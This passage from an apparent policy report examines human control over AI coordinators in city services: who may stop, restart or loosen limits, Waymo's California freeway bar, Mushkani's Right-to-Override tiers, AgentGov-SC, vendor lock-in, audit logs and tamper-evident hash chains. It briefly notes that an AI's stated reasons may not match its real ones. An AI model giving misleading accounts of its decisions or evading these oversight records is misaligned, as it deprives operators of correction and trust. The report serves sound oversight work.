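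The level switches could run the remaining stations if their sensors worked. The utility would still have to decide, before it cut any jobs, which stations would get an operator first. Borrowing staff from neighbouring utilities could help after a local failure, but it would help less if the neighbours used the same AI and had to take over from it on the same day.

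## Who sets, changes and overrides the limits

A water utility with enough trained operators still has to decide which of them may stop its AI coordinator and who may restart it. Someone also needs the authority to change the 22-foot threshold that protects the fire reserve.

### Five separate powers

Control over a limit consists of five powers, which different people can hold. At the pumping station, they could work like this:

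- Setting the limit. The fire authority and the utility's engineer arrive at the threshold of 22 feet.
- Changing it. The town gains 25 homes, which need another half a foot of standby storage, so the utility raises the threshold to 22.5 feet.
- Granting an exception. During a weekend repair, the fire authority lets the standby storage and the fire reserve share the same water. The threshold drops to 14 feet until Monday morning.
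- Stopping the AI. A duty operator withdraws the AI's permissions, and the level switch takes over.
- Restarting it. The chief engineer finds the fault, confirms the repair and restores the permissions.

An exception ends on a fixed date, while a change lasts until someone makes another. If the utility recorded the 14-foot threshold for the weekend repair as a change, it could stay in place for years.

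Stopping the AI is also less risky than restarting it where a level switch can safely take over the pumps. A needless stop loses only some energy savings, but a mistaken restart can return the pumps to an AI that still has the fault. It therefore makes sense to let every duty operator stop the AI but to require two people to restart it or loosen a limit. At least one of them should be someone whose performance the utility does not judge by the electricity bill.

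Software can help enforce limits on who may grant exceptions. In Joshi and colleagues' policy language, one rule forbids an action, a second permits it for anyone with a credential from a named authority, and a third ranks the second above the first. In their example, an agent can export a regulated dataset only with a credential from the compliance authority. The runtime check at the pumping station could similarly reject any plan that takes the tank below 22 feet unless it came with the fire authority's signed and dated consent. The prototype only simulates credential checks, so it doesn't show that such a system would catch a forged credential.

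### Who holds the powers today

In services that already use automation, several kinds of organisation share the powers:

- Duty operators mainly hold the power to stop. Those at Google's data centres can switch the cooling back to ordinary automation at any time.
- Utilities and building owners set and change most everyday limits. Facility managers decided which conditions were acceptable in the chiller trials, and TenneT's engineers decide which grid plans go on the operators' shortlist.
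- Regulators set minimum rules and can restrict a service through its permit.
- City governments have powers that vary by service. A local fire authority can determine how much water a tank must hold, but California's cities cannot decide whether driverless taxis may use their streets.
- Vendors hold whatever powers their software and contracts give them. Waymo decides when its cars ask for help, and it can send new instructions to the whole fleet.

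### Load shedding and the need for authority on the spot

Grid operators can cut power to some customers to protect the rest of the grid, which is one of the most drastic powers anyone holds over a city service. In North America, reliability standards prescribe emergency operations and automatic load shedding when the grid's frequency falls, a sign that demand exceeds supply. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, cites these standards as a model because they combine preset configurations with time limits on authority.

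The people who set the limits can decide beforehand which lines to disconnect and in what order, so that automatic equipment or an operator can carry out the plan without consulting anyone. Consulting someone during the emergency would take too long. In the 2003 blackout, the final cascade took about seven minutes, and a five-minute call to a manager would have used up most of that time.

FirstEnergy's operators held this power in 2003 but did not understand how badly they needed it because their alarms were down. Whoever gives operators a power must therefore also give them the information they need to use it.

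An AI coordinator could choose faster than an operator which customers to disconnect. But if its only goal were to minimise cost, it might disconnect the same district every time, even though nobody had decided that this district should bear the burden. People need to set the order of disconnections, or at least the rules for choosing it, before they let the AI decide.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

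On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, and it kept the power to allow them back.

Two incidents prompted the order. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo noted that neither incident caused injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV nevertheless saw "an imminent hazard to public safety", because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that similar incidents had happened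 on 18 May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

In May, Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, then resumed them in late July after software updates. The DMV has mentioned "prior restrictions" following the May incidents, so the restart may not have been the company's decision alone. The division of authority was clearer in November. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume.

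The table shows who holds each power over driverless cars in California.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Set | The DMV, through regulations and permits, for the operating conditions that each company describes |
| Change | The DMV, which can reduce a fleet, its area, its road types or its hours, or require a person in the car |
| Grant an exception | First responders, who can direct a driverless truck onto a local road that is normally closed to it |
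| Stop | Waymo for its fleet, local emergency officials within an area, the DMV through permits |
| Restart | The DMV, when it has imposed the restriction |

The DMV has had these intermediate options only since April. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. A regulator whose only tool is a complete shutdown may hesitate to use it. When cars from another company, Cruise, blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut down the whole service, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The freeway bar is similarly limited, because Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, though some trips will take longer.

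The condition for restarting is less precise. The DMV's public statement gives no number of successful tests, and Potter reports no timetable. A numerical threshold could look like the compliance bound described earlier in this report. To show with 95% confidence that its cars handle at least 99% of construction closures correctly, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure, or about 3,000 for 99.9%. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it could collect this evidence without putting driverless cars back on them. But a count alone would not be enough if most of the closures looked alike.

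The order also applies only within California. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets voluntarily, so resuming them in Phoenix, for instance, does not depend on California's DMV.

#### What cities want and what they can do

Some cities want more say over driverless cars. In September 2026, San Diego's council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how the cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Local transport officials again called for greater local control after the freeway bar and an incident at a trolley station, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

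Cities have good reasons to ask for a say in the limits on self-driving cars, since stalled cars delay their buses and fire crews. But if every city wrote its own rules, a car could be subject to several sets of limits on one trip. One compromise would leave rules on the cars' design to the state and give cities a say over particular streets, hours and events, where local knowledge matters most.

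Officials who lack formal powers use informal ones. According to the California Assembly paper, Mayor Daniel Lurie personally contacted Waymo's chief executive during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 to demand that the company remove its cars from the streets. The mayor of a small town might not be able to reach a company's chief executive.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal and Mila, proposes a formal way for residents and civic bodies to interrupt automated city services. It has three levels:

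| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| 2: municipal pause | Designated municipal controller | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3: civic-board hold | Standing board with community representatives | The impact is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

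Any resident may file a request, but only the municipal controller or the board can approve a pause or hold. They have to cite a measurement that has passed its threshold. A duty engineer may act before all the evidence is available if immediate harm is plausible. At every level, the service can switch only to a fallback mode that engineers have already validated. Each override requires a public notice, a log and a report, and a hold by the board also requires a plan to reduce the harm.

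The three levels could keep an AI switched off for just over 33 days if used one after another. Mushkani does not specify whether a board may renew a hold, or who approves the restart when the hold expires.

An expiry date also affects who bears the burden of proof. When a 30-day hold expires, people who want the AI to stay off need new grounds. California's freeway bar has no end date, so Waymo has to show that its cars are safe. An open-ended stop does little harm if the AI only saves energy and a level switch can do its job. It does more harm if people rely on the service, which is a reason to set a date for reviewing the evidence even if the stop has no end date.

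#### The disparity ratio

To detect unfair harm, Mushkani compares a designated group with everyone else:

*D = (hₚ ÷ bₚ) ÷ (hₒ ÷ bₒ)*

Here *h* is the harm, such as electricity customers needed but did not get, and *b* is a baseline, such as their normal demand. The letter *p* marks the protected group and *o* everyone else. If protected customers lose 6% of their electricity and others lose 5%, *D* is 1.2, which is Mushkani's default trigger for an override.

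Two other default triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours (about one every 14 months) and 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours. All these numbers are illustrations for cities to replace with their own. Municipal staff and community organisations advised on what to measure but did not endorse any threshold.

#### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations:

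| Simulation | Without override | With override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding over one day | Disparity of 5.61 | Disparity of 0.69 | General customers lose 62.29 MWh instead of 26.78 MWh |
| Heating a community centre on a cold day | 2 discomfort-hours for older visitors | None | 77 kWh, or 1.1% more energy |
| Signals at 16 junctions | Median pedestrian wait of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6 seconds more mean vehicle delay |

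In the first simulation, the protected customers had medical or accessibility needs. The override left the total shortfall at 76.51 MWh but cut their share from 49.72 to 14.22 MWh. The paper does not list each group's normal demand, but the results imply it. Without the override, protected customers lost 49.72 ÷ 26.78 = 1.857 times as much energy as general customers. For the disparity to be 5.61, general customers' demand must have been 5.61 ÷ 1.857 = 3.02 times as large. The same figure reproduces the second result:

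*(14.22 ÷ 62.29) × 3.02 = 0.69*

Protected customers therefore accounted for about a quarter of demand, and a proportional share of the shortfall would have been 19 MWh. The override reduced their loss below that share. General customers lost electricity at 1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.45 times the protected group's rate, which would break a 1.2 limit that applied in both directions. The protected group would have had to lose between 16.5 and 21.7 MWh to satisfy such a limit. Giving priority to people who depend on medical equipment may well be right, but it is different from equal treatment, and the people who set the limit should state which they intend.

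The fall from 5.61 to 0.69 does not show how much an override would help on a real grid. All the data were synthetic, and the original controller minimised a weighted cost that disadvantaged the protected group by design, so a fairer one would have left less to correct. Mushkani presents the results as relative effects, not as forecasts for any city.

The community centre had older visitors until 10 p.m., but its heating schedule turned the temperature down at 8 p.m. The override let staff report that people were still there. An override is an easy fix for an unusual evening, but if the same group comes every week, someone should change the schedule.

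The traffic override took effect when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeded 60 seconds or buses strayed too far from their intended spacing. It switched the signals to a fixed plan with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses. Mean pedestrian waits fell by 48.2 seconds, while each vehicle lost 6 seconds. If each vehicle carries one person, total waiting falls whenever there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles. Buses deviated from their intended spacing by an average of 0.87 minutes instead of 1.59.

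#### What the proof assumes

Mushkani also offers a proof that disparity stays at or below the threshold while a municipal pause or civic-board hold is active. The proof assumes that the fallback keeps the ratio within the threshold at every moment, which is most of its conclusion. It then infers that disparity over the whole period is also within the threshold, which does not always follow.

Suppose the fallback keeps the ratio at exactly 1.2 for two hours:

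| | Protected customers | General customers | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Lose 6 of 20 MWh (30%) | Lose 5 of 20 MWh (25%) | 1.2 |
| Hour 2 | Lose 2.4 of 20 MWh (12%) | Lose 8 of 80 MWh (10%) | 1.2 |
| Both hours | Lose 8.4 of 40 MWh (21%) | Lose 13 of 100 MWh (13%) | 1.6 |

The protected group does worse overall because more of its demand falls in the hour with the deeper cuts. The proof holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls in proportion, but a city cannot count on that, so it should measure disparity over the whole outage as well as at each moment.

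### Choosing a fairness threshold

The disparity ratio depends heavily on how people define the group. Suppose protected customers live in two districts with equal demand. One loses 30% of its electricity and the other loses none, so the average loss is 15%. If general customers lose 15%, the ratio is 1.0 and no override follows, although one protected district has lost twice the share that general customers have. Measuring each district separately would reveal the problem.

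The ratio can also be high when the harm is trivial. Losses of 0.12% and 0.10% produce the same ratio, 1.2, as losses of 60% and 50%. If a small outage affects only the protected group, the formula divides by zero. A usable threshold therefore needs a minimum amount of harm and a rule for outages in which nobody else loses power.

Better measurements can reduce customers' privacy. To calculate the ratio, a utility has to know which customers have medical needs, and those customers may not want it to keep such a list. Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments would need privacy protections.

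### Expert and civic control

Engineers understand the infrastructure better than board members do. A board member might want to close a tank's outlet to save water without realising that this would cut off a fire crew. Mushkani's proposal largely answers this objection by letting the board switch only to fallback modes that engineers have validated as safe. The board judges whether the harm justifies a switch. But if engineers validate only one fallback, the board has little choice, so community representatives need to take part before the AI goes into service. Mushkani provides for this with joint exercises in which operators and community organisations rehearse possible failures.

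Civic control is harder when decisions must be made quickly. A two-hour power shortage will usually be over before a board can meet. Even a full-time regulator can take days. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after the first of the two November incidents. A board is better suited to dealing with recurring harm, such as months of long waits at the same crossing. It can also approve the order of power cuts before an emergency.

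The case for civic control rests mainly on legitimacy. Engineers can calculate that a new signal plan delays each vehicle by 6 seconds, but their training does not equip them to judge whether that delay is a fair exchange for shorter pedestrian waits. A civic board is not necessarily representative, though, since people with free evenings and strong opinions are more likely to serve on one.

Anyone who can stop a service can also use that power strategically. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A neighbourhood group with a formal override might cite pedestrian waits when its real aim is to keep through traffic out. Operators might stop an AI that threatens their jobs, and managers might reject a valid request because a pause would hurt their results. Mushkani lists strategic overrides among the problems that real deployments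 would have to solve.

Purely tactical requests are harder to make if a request requires a measurement that has passed its threshold, and publishing every request and refusal would reveal patterns on both sides. On balance, it seems best for elected or civic bodies to set priorities and fairness thresholds in advance, and for operators to stop the AI immediately when safety requires it. After serious harm, a restart should require agreement from both an engineer and a representative of the people affected. No field trial has tested this division of authority, so a city would do well to start with a service where a mistaken pause does little damage, such as heating in public buildings.

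### When agencies disagree

A civic board for one service cannot settle a dispute with another. The architecture by Butt and colleagues, which they call AgentGov-SC, tries to cover this gap with three layers of control:

- The agent layer governs one AI. Software enforces its rules, watches for changes in its behaviour and keeps records.
- The orchestration layer governs how AIs affect each other. It defines which systems may exchange signals and which combinations of actions are off limits. It contains 12 of the 25 measures.
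- The city layer faces residents. They can contest an outcome that several systems caused together, and officials watch for harm that falls mostly on one group.

The number of layers that apply depends on the AI's level of autonomy and its possible effect on the public. Butt and colleagues illustrate the levels with systems in the United Arab Emirates.

| Level | Role of the AI | Layers in use | Example |
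|---|---|---|---|
| G1: advisory | Recommends; a person authorises | Agent | Falcon Eye surveillance in Abu Dhabi |
| G2: assistive | Carries out bounded tasks under human review | Agent | Rammas, a utility's customer-service assistant |
| G3: semi-autonomous | Makes decisions within a set scope; people step in when needed | Agent, basic orchestration | Oyoon, Dubai's police camera network |
| G4: autonomous-critical | Controls critical infrastructure; people can override it | Agent, orchestration, basic city | Gas-turbine control at Dubai's electricity and water utility |
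| G5: autonomous-systemic | Many AIs interact across agencies and vendors | All three in full | None documented |

An AI moves from G3 to G4 if it autonomously controls infrastructure whose failure directly endangers people or essential services, and its work also creates dependencies between organisations. An AI that changes the pump start level without approval meets the first condition. It meets the second once it joins the cold stores and bus chargers in the shared plan for the electricity feeder. The water utility could therefore need much stronger oversight even though its software had not changed.

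Butt and colleagues assigned the levels themselves from public information and accept that other assessors might choose differently. The choice matters to residents because the city layer is off at G3. A driver whom the camera network flags for a fine would have no right to use that layer unless the case also involved a system at a higher level.

#### A scenario with three agencies

Butt and colleagues illustrate the architecture with a hypothetical afternoon on a Dubai highway. The temperature is above 48°C, a metro closure has sent about 15,000 extra commuters onto the road, and a cable fails at a substation. The electricity utility's AI cuts power to some traffic signals because it has classified them as deferrable. The traffic agency's AI responds to the congestion with longer green lights on the highway, which pushes queues into residential streets. Police cameras then record more violations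 there, and drivers receive fines for behaviour that the other two systems helped to cause.

Dubai has a committee that brings several of these agencies together, but it meets quarterly. Another body coordinates them in declared emergencies. The hypothetical crisis builds over 90 minutes and no emergency is declared, so neither would intervene.

Under AgentGov-SC, the utility's AI would need clearance before it cut power to traffic signals. If the trouble spread anyway, the architecture would identify it as a joint event after an estimated 30 minutes, and all three agencies would see the same information. A driver could later contest the fine based on the whole chain of events.

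Someone would still have to choose between keeping the signals on and protecting the electricity supply for air conditioning. The architecture's five rules for resolving conflicts cover differences between legal and technical frameworks, such as how long to keep data or which deadline for reporting an incident comes first. They don't rank one agency's goal above another's. Butt and colleagues call these political questions, and a city would have to answer them beforehand or name an official to decide when a conflict arises.

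Nobody has implemented AgentGov-SC. The scenario is also not entirely consistent, since the signals lose power even though the first measure should have blocked the cut. Residents and frontline operators did not help design AgentGov-SC, and Butt and colleagues acknowledge that these groups might have set different priorities.

A simpler start would be an agreement between two agencies, for example that the utility must warn traffic controllers before it cuts power to signals. Butt and colleagues accept that such agreements could fill part of the gap. But the agreements become harder to manage as the number of systems grows, because three systems form 3 pairs and ten form 45. A shared layer therefore makes more sense for a city with many interacting AIs than for one with two or three.

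### Emergency powers

Emergencies can justify giving one official authority over several services for a short time. In one narrow example, California's local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area without first proving that the cars are at fault, and a company that does not comply risks restrictions on its permit or a suspension, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

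Powers that depend on a formal declaration may go unused. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency in 2003, and in the invented Dubai crisis, neither of the two committees is clearly responsible. A measurement could trigger these powers instead. For instance, if the load on the 100 MW feeder stayed above its limit for five minutes, the grid operator could gain authority over all three services' recovery for the next two hours. The agreement should name a second meter to confirm the reading, so that a faulty sensor doesn't transfer authority by mistake.

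The opposite danger is that an emergency power outlasts the emergency. An automatic expiry helps only if the person who used the power cannot renew it alone. Mushkani's levels partly separate these roles, because a duty engineer's stop lasts four hours and a municipal controller must decide on any longer pause. A storm can last longer than four hours, so a workable plan also needs a deputy who can approve an extension at night.

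### When a vendor controls the system in practice

A contract can take away powers that the law or an organisation chart appears to grant. If an AI coordinator runs on a vendor's computers and only the vendor's staff can switch it off, the utility has the right to stop it but must rely on the vendor to do so. The longest emergency call to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut took 53 minutes, more than the 50 minutes available in the stuck-sensor example. A utility that depended on a similar hotline could lose its fire reserve while it waited for help.

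Enforcement can also depend on the company being regulated, as it does with California's new traffic notices. The California DMV presents them as a way for police to cite companies for moving violations. An officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The California Assembly paper finds no specified penalties and no clear way for police to confirm that the DMV received the notice. If officers also sent a copy directly to the DMV, it would not have to rely on the company to pass the notice on.

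Vendors can also change limits. A software update might make an AI delay the pumps more often, even if nobody at the utility changed a threshold. Central updates are useful, but they let one company alter thousands of machines at once. A utility could require notice of each update and run the new version in shadow mode before letting it act.

Butt and colleagues warn that vendor contracts frequently restrict access to a system's internal workings, and that adding controls to an existing system can be expensive. They give no figures on how common such restrictions are. The utility should negotiate before the purchase, when it can still choose another supplier. The contract should let the utility, without the vendor's help, stop the AI, read and change its limits, retrieve its records and return to the fallback mode. It should also prevent the vendor from switching the AI off without notice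 over an unpaid bill or an expired licence, because that would give the vendor a power to stop the service that no public body had granted.

Before signing, the utility can test these terms by disconnecting the vendor during a trial on a mild day. If the utility's operators then cannot withdraw the AI's permissions or see which settings it has changed, then regardless of the contract, the vendor still controls part of the service.

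## Records, audits and public disclosure

A contract that lets a utility retrieve its AI coordinator's records helps only if the records are detailed enough to reconstruct a decision. An audit log should show what data the AI received, what it proposed and did, and who authorised its actions, in a form outsiders can check.

### What a log entry needs to contain

Suppose the tank at the pumping station is at 24.2 feet at 5 p.m., with the pumps off and 150 minutes of peak demand ahead. The AI proposes raising the pump start level from 23.5 to 24.5 feet, which would start the pumps at once. The utility requires an operator's approval for this change. A full entry would have eight parts:

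| Part | Entry for this command | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 5:00:00: depth 24.2 feet on the main sensor, 24.1 on a second gauge; pumps off; forecast demand 300 gallons a minute until 7:30 | Whether the AI had accurate, current data |
| Model version | Planner 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of its instructions and tools | Which software to rerun |
| Limits in force | Fire reserve 22 feet; start level 23.5 to 24.5 feet; safety margin 0.325 feet | Which rules applied at the time |
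| Proposal | Raise the start level from 23.5 to 24.5 feet | What the AI asked for |
| Check result | 5:00:01: passed; lowest predicted depth 22.7 feet, or 22.375 after the margin | Whether the check calculated correctly |
| Approver | 5:01:10: duty operator 7 | Who agreed, and that they took at most 69 seconds |
| Command sent | 5:01:12: start level 24.5 feet; controller reads back 24.5 | Whether the equipment received the approved value |
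| Physical outcome | Pumps deliver 200 gallons a minute from 5:01:30; lowest depth 22.6 feet, at 7:30 | Whether the prediction was right |

With the pumps running, the tank loses 0.01 feet a minute, so the predicted low point is 24.2 − 1.5 = 22.7 feet. At the old start level, the pumps would have stayed off for another 23 minutes and the tank would have fallen to about 22.2 feet, leaving less than the required margin above the fire reserve. An investigator can repeat both calculations from the entry and see that the change was sensible.

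Leaving out part of an entry can lead to a wrong conclusion. If this entry omitted the threshold in force at the time and the utility later raised it to 22.5 feet, an auditor who applied the new threshold would think the check had failed, since 22.375 is below 22.5. If the log ended with the command, it wouldn't show whether a tripped breaker had kept the pumps off.

The log must also include proposals that the check blocked, approvals that operators refused and any overrides. It must include measurements at regular intervals even when nothing changes, because otherwise an AI's failure to act when it should have would leave no trace. The Greek grid assistant built by Mylonas and colleagues logs every tool call with its arguments, time, status and summarised output, along with each approval decision.

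### Why an AI's stated reasons are weaker evidence

An AI coordinator built on a language model can explain its proposals, but the model also generates the explanation, which may not give the real reason. The coordinator might say it raised the start level because of hot weather when the weather had no effect on the proposal. The Greek assistant often gave unsupported numbers when it ran without its governance layer, and its explanations could be just as unreliable.

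If the inputs were logged, an investigator can do a better test by running the same model version on them with a mild forecast in place of the hot one. Because a language model's answers vary, the investigator might run the model 20 times with each forecast. If the AI raises the start level in 19 of the hot runs and 18 of the mild ones, the hot forecast made little difference. The test needs the old model, so the contract should require the vendor to keep it.

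Some AI systems leave more direct evidence. The chiller controller described earlier usually chooses actions based on their predicted energy use and uncertainty penalty. A log of both numbers for the chosen action and its closest alternatives would therefore show the basis for most choices.

The AI's stated reasons are still worth keeping if they are labeled in the log as its own account. They can help investigators decide what to check, and a reason that contradicts the measurements may be an early sign of a fault.

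### How chained hashes expose changes to a log

Someone who has made a mistake may be tempted to edit the log afterwards. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function converts a record of any length into a short code, or digest, and even a small change to the record should produce a different digest. In a chained log, each digest also depends on the one before it. Rafy uses this formula for TwinGridShield's log:

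*hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)*

Here *rₜ* is the new record, *hₜ₋₁* is the previous entry's digest and *H* is the hash function.

As an example, this toy hash function multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The records below are pump start levels in tenths of a foot, and the chain starts from a digest of 0.

| Entry | Record | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
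| 1 | 235 | 0 × 7 + 235 = 235 | 235 |
| 2 | 245 | 235 × 7 + 245 = 1,890 | 890 |
| 3 | 240 | 890 × 7 + 240 = 6,470 | 470 |

Suppose someone changes the second record from 245 to 235. An auditor who recalculates its digest gets 880, which does not match the stored 890. If the forger also replaces 890 with 880, the third entry no longer matches, because 880 × 7 + 240 = 6,400, which gives a digest of 400 instead of the stored 470.

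The toy function is insecure, since a record of 1,245 would produce the same digest as 245. With a real function such as SHA-256, no one knows of a practical way to find a second record with the same digest. Rafy's software verified a chain of 4,000 records, and in a separate test it detected a change to an earlier decision.

Chaining cannot show whether a record was true when it was entered. If the depth sensor sticks at 24 feet, the chain protects the false reading just as it would a true one. Chaining also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log, such as a crew starting a pump from a local panel that does not report to the control room. Other evidence can help with both problems. The station's pumps use about 8 kW, so if they ran from 5:01 to 7:30, as logged, they should have used about 20 kWh. If the electricity company's meter recorded only 2 kWh, the log is probably wrong.

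A person who controls the whole log can rewrite it. After changing the second record to 235, they could replace the last two digests with 880 and 400, and every calculation would match again. To guard against this, the utility can store checkpoints outside its control by sending its latest digest to the regulator every hour. The regulator will then hold 470 and can see that a chain ending in 400 is not the original. Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be changed without detection, so the interval should be shorter for services where an hour matters.

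Rafy's records contain a digest of the grid's state rather than the measurements themselves. An investigator can use the digest to confirm that a saved copy of the measurements is genuine, but cannot recover the measurements from it, so the operator has to keep them too.

### Four kinds of audit

A genuine log shows what happened, but not whether the limits were good or residents were better off. Answering those questions requires different audits, often by different people.

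| Audit | Who could do it | Access they need | How independence can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits: do they protect the right things? | Engineers from another utility, with the fire authority | The limits, the calculations and the authority behind each one | The reviewers helped to write the limits |
| Software: does it enforce the limits? | A testing laboratory or public audit office | The code or a working copy, permission settings and test data | The vendor chooses the tests |
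| Past operation: did the AI and the staff follow the rules? | The regulator or an outside auditor | The complete log, the checkpoints and another company's meter data | The utility chooses which days to hand over |
| Effects on residents: who gained and who lost? | An ombudsman, a university or a community group | Pressure readings, outages and complaints by district | The utility decides which harms and groups to count |

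A system that passes one audit may still fail another. Suppose the AI's evening pumping plan keeps the tank above its fire reserve but lowers the water pressure for 30 homes at the top of a hill. If the pressure stays just above the legal minimum, the system could pass audits of its limits, software and log. An auditor would have to compare districts to find that the same homes get low pressure every night. This comparison does not require access to the AI's code.

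Software and people can divide the work of auditing past operation. If an AI proposes one change an hour at each of 20 stations, it makes 175,200 proposals a year. Software can recalculate every check result, while people read a sample, which the auditor must choose, and look for problems that no rule covers.

An audit's independence also depends on the auditor's tools. An auditor who tests a release check against the developer's own grid model, as in TwinGridShield's main experiment, will miss any error in that model.

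*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit first had to develop an assessment framework because the government had none. The court also found that withdrawing an algorithm can carry risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An audit of an AI coordinator should therefore also examine the fallback that would replace it.

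Many cities would struggle to audit their AI systems themselves. According to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), local and regional authorities use most of the Dutch public sector's AI systems, but few local audit bodies examine them, and only sporadically. Council members doubted that they knew enough about AI. A team shared by several cities might be more realistic than an expert in each one.

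An operator's own investigation is also useful, because the operator knows its system and can start at once. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported on the April 2025 blackout within two months, using its own records and the data others had supplied so far. It concluded that its daily planning calculations had been appropriate, assuming generators met their obligations. The later international investigation also identified weaknesses in grid operation. According to pv magazine, staff switched important voltage-control equipment by hand, which slowed the response, and could not see in real time how far generators were falling short on voltage support.

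### What the Iberian blackout investigation required

The important events in the blackout in Spain and Portugal took place within seconds, and the evidence investigators needed belonged to many companies. The blackout was not an AI failure, but a city with several AI coordinators would face the same problem when investigating a failure.

ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up an expert panel two weeks after the blackout. According to its *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members and was led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which were not directly affected. More than half of the members came from regulators. The Spanish and Portuguese grid operators also had seats, which gave the panel their technical knowledge without putting them in charge. Spain's regulator was also a member, although the investigation covered Spanish rules.

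On 28 May 2025, ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish government because distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. In the letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), it promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use them only for the investigation. All parties had provided data by mid-July, according to ENTSO-E (2025), but the panel still had to check whether the data were complete.

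Collecting the data took five months and about 150 formal requests, and the panel could not reconstruct the events accurately until August, according to Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025). The panel had more than 300 gigabytes of data to analyse, and more than 75 experts took part, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes in March 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout.

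Some evidence was still missing:

| Missing evidence | Why it was missing | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault records from some generators that disconnected before the collapse | The owners said they had none | The panel could not determine why those units disconnected |
| Actual output of generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar | Distribution companies had no access to it | The panel had to estimate their role; two inverter makers volunteered combined data |
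| Precisely synchronised times | Not all companies' clocks matched closely enough | The exact order of some events is uncertain |
| Measurements from parts of the grid that the main operators could not fully observe | Too little monitoring | The panel estimated some losses and may have missed others |

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* shows why the timing of records mattered. Generation at two substations near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820, 0.36 seconds apart. If one company's clock had been half a second slow, the two events could have appeared in the wrong order. The recorded voltage at the earlier event was 435.4 kV, but because of how the instruments calculate and timestamp voltage, this figure could already include the effect of the disconnection. Investigators therefore couldn't use it as a reliable measurement of the voltage beforehand.

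In the 57 seconds before the first major disconnection, demand on the local distribution grids appeared to rise by about 317 MW. The factual report could not establish whether customers were using more electricity, rooftop panels were switching off, or both. The panel later used data from inverter makers to help attribute part of the rise to rooftop solar in its final report.

In WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), Paul McArdle quotes the panel's own caveats and questions how complete its diagram of causes can be. The gaps are a serious problem for explaining why a particular plant disconnected, but less so for the overall explanation of rising voltage and cascading disconnections, because instruments in many places recorded both.

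Spain's difficulties were avoidable. Grid operators in Portugal and France collected the necessary data and delivered them on time, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The panel's recommendations are all voluntary, and Power Magazine lists several for future investigations. Companies would have a permanent agreement on sharing data and hold joint drills to make sure they could deliver standardised evidence within 24 hours. Grid operators would also save a common model of the grid immediately after a major event.

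A city could adopt similar rules before it connects AI coordinators across services. If the water pumps, cold stores and bus chargers overloaded their shared feeder, investigators would need synchronised logs from all three and from the feeder's meter. They would also need each AI's model version and forecast at the time, which could easily be lost if a vendor updated the software the next day. Butt and colleagues point out that when a resident challenges an agency's decision, the agency may have no access to the logs of other systems that contributed to the harm. An agreement to share logs after an incident would help agencies get them.

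### Public algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the software that authorities use to make or support decisions. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers together. Amsterdam's register initially covered only three uses, according to Silicon Canals, and it became part of the Dutch national register on 1 January 2025. The national register listed more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations in April 2026, with a target of 1,600 algorithms by the end of the year, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026).

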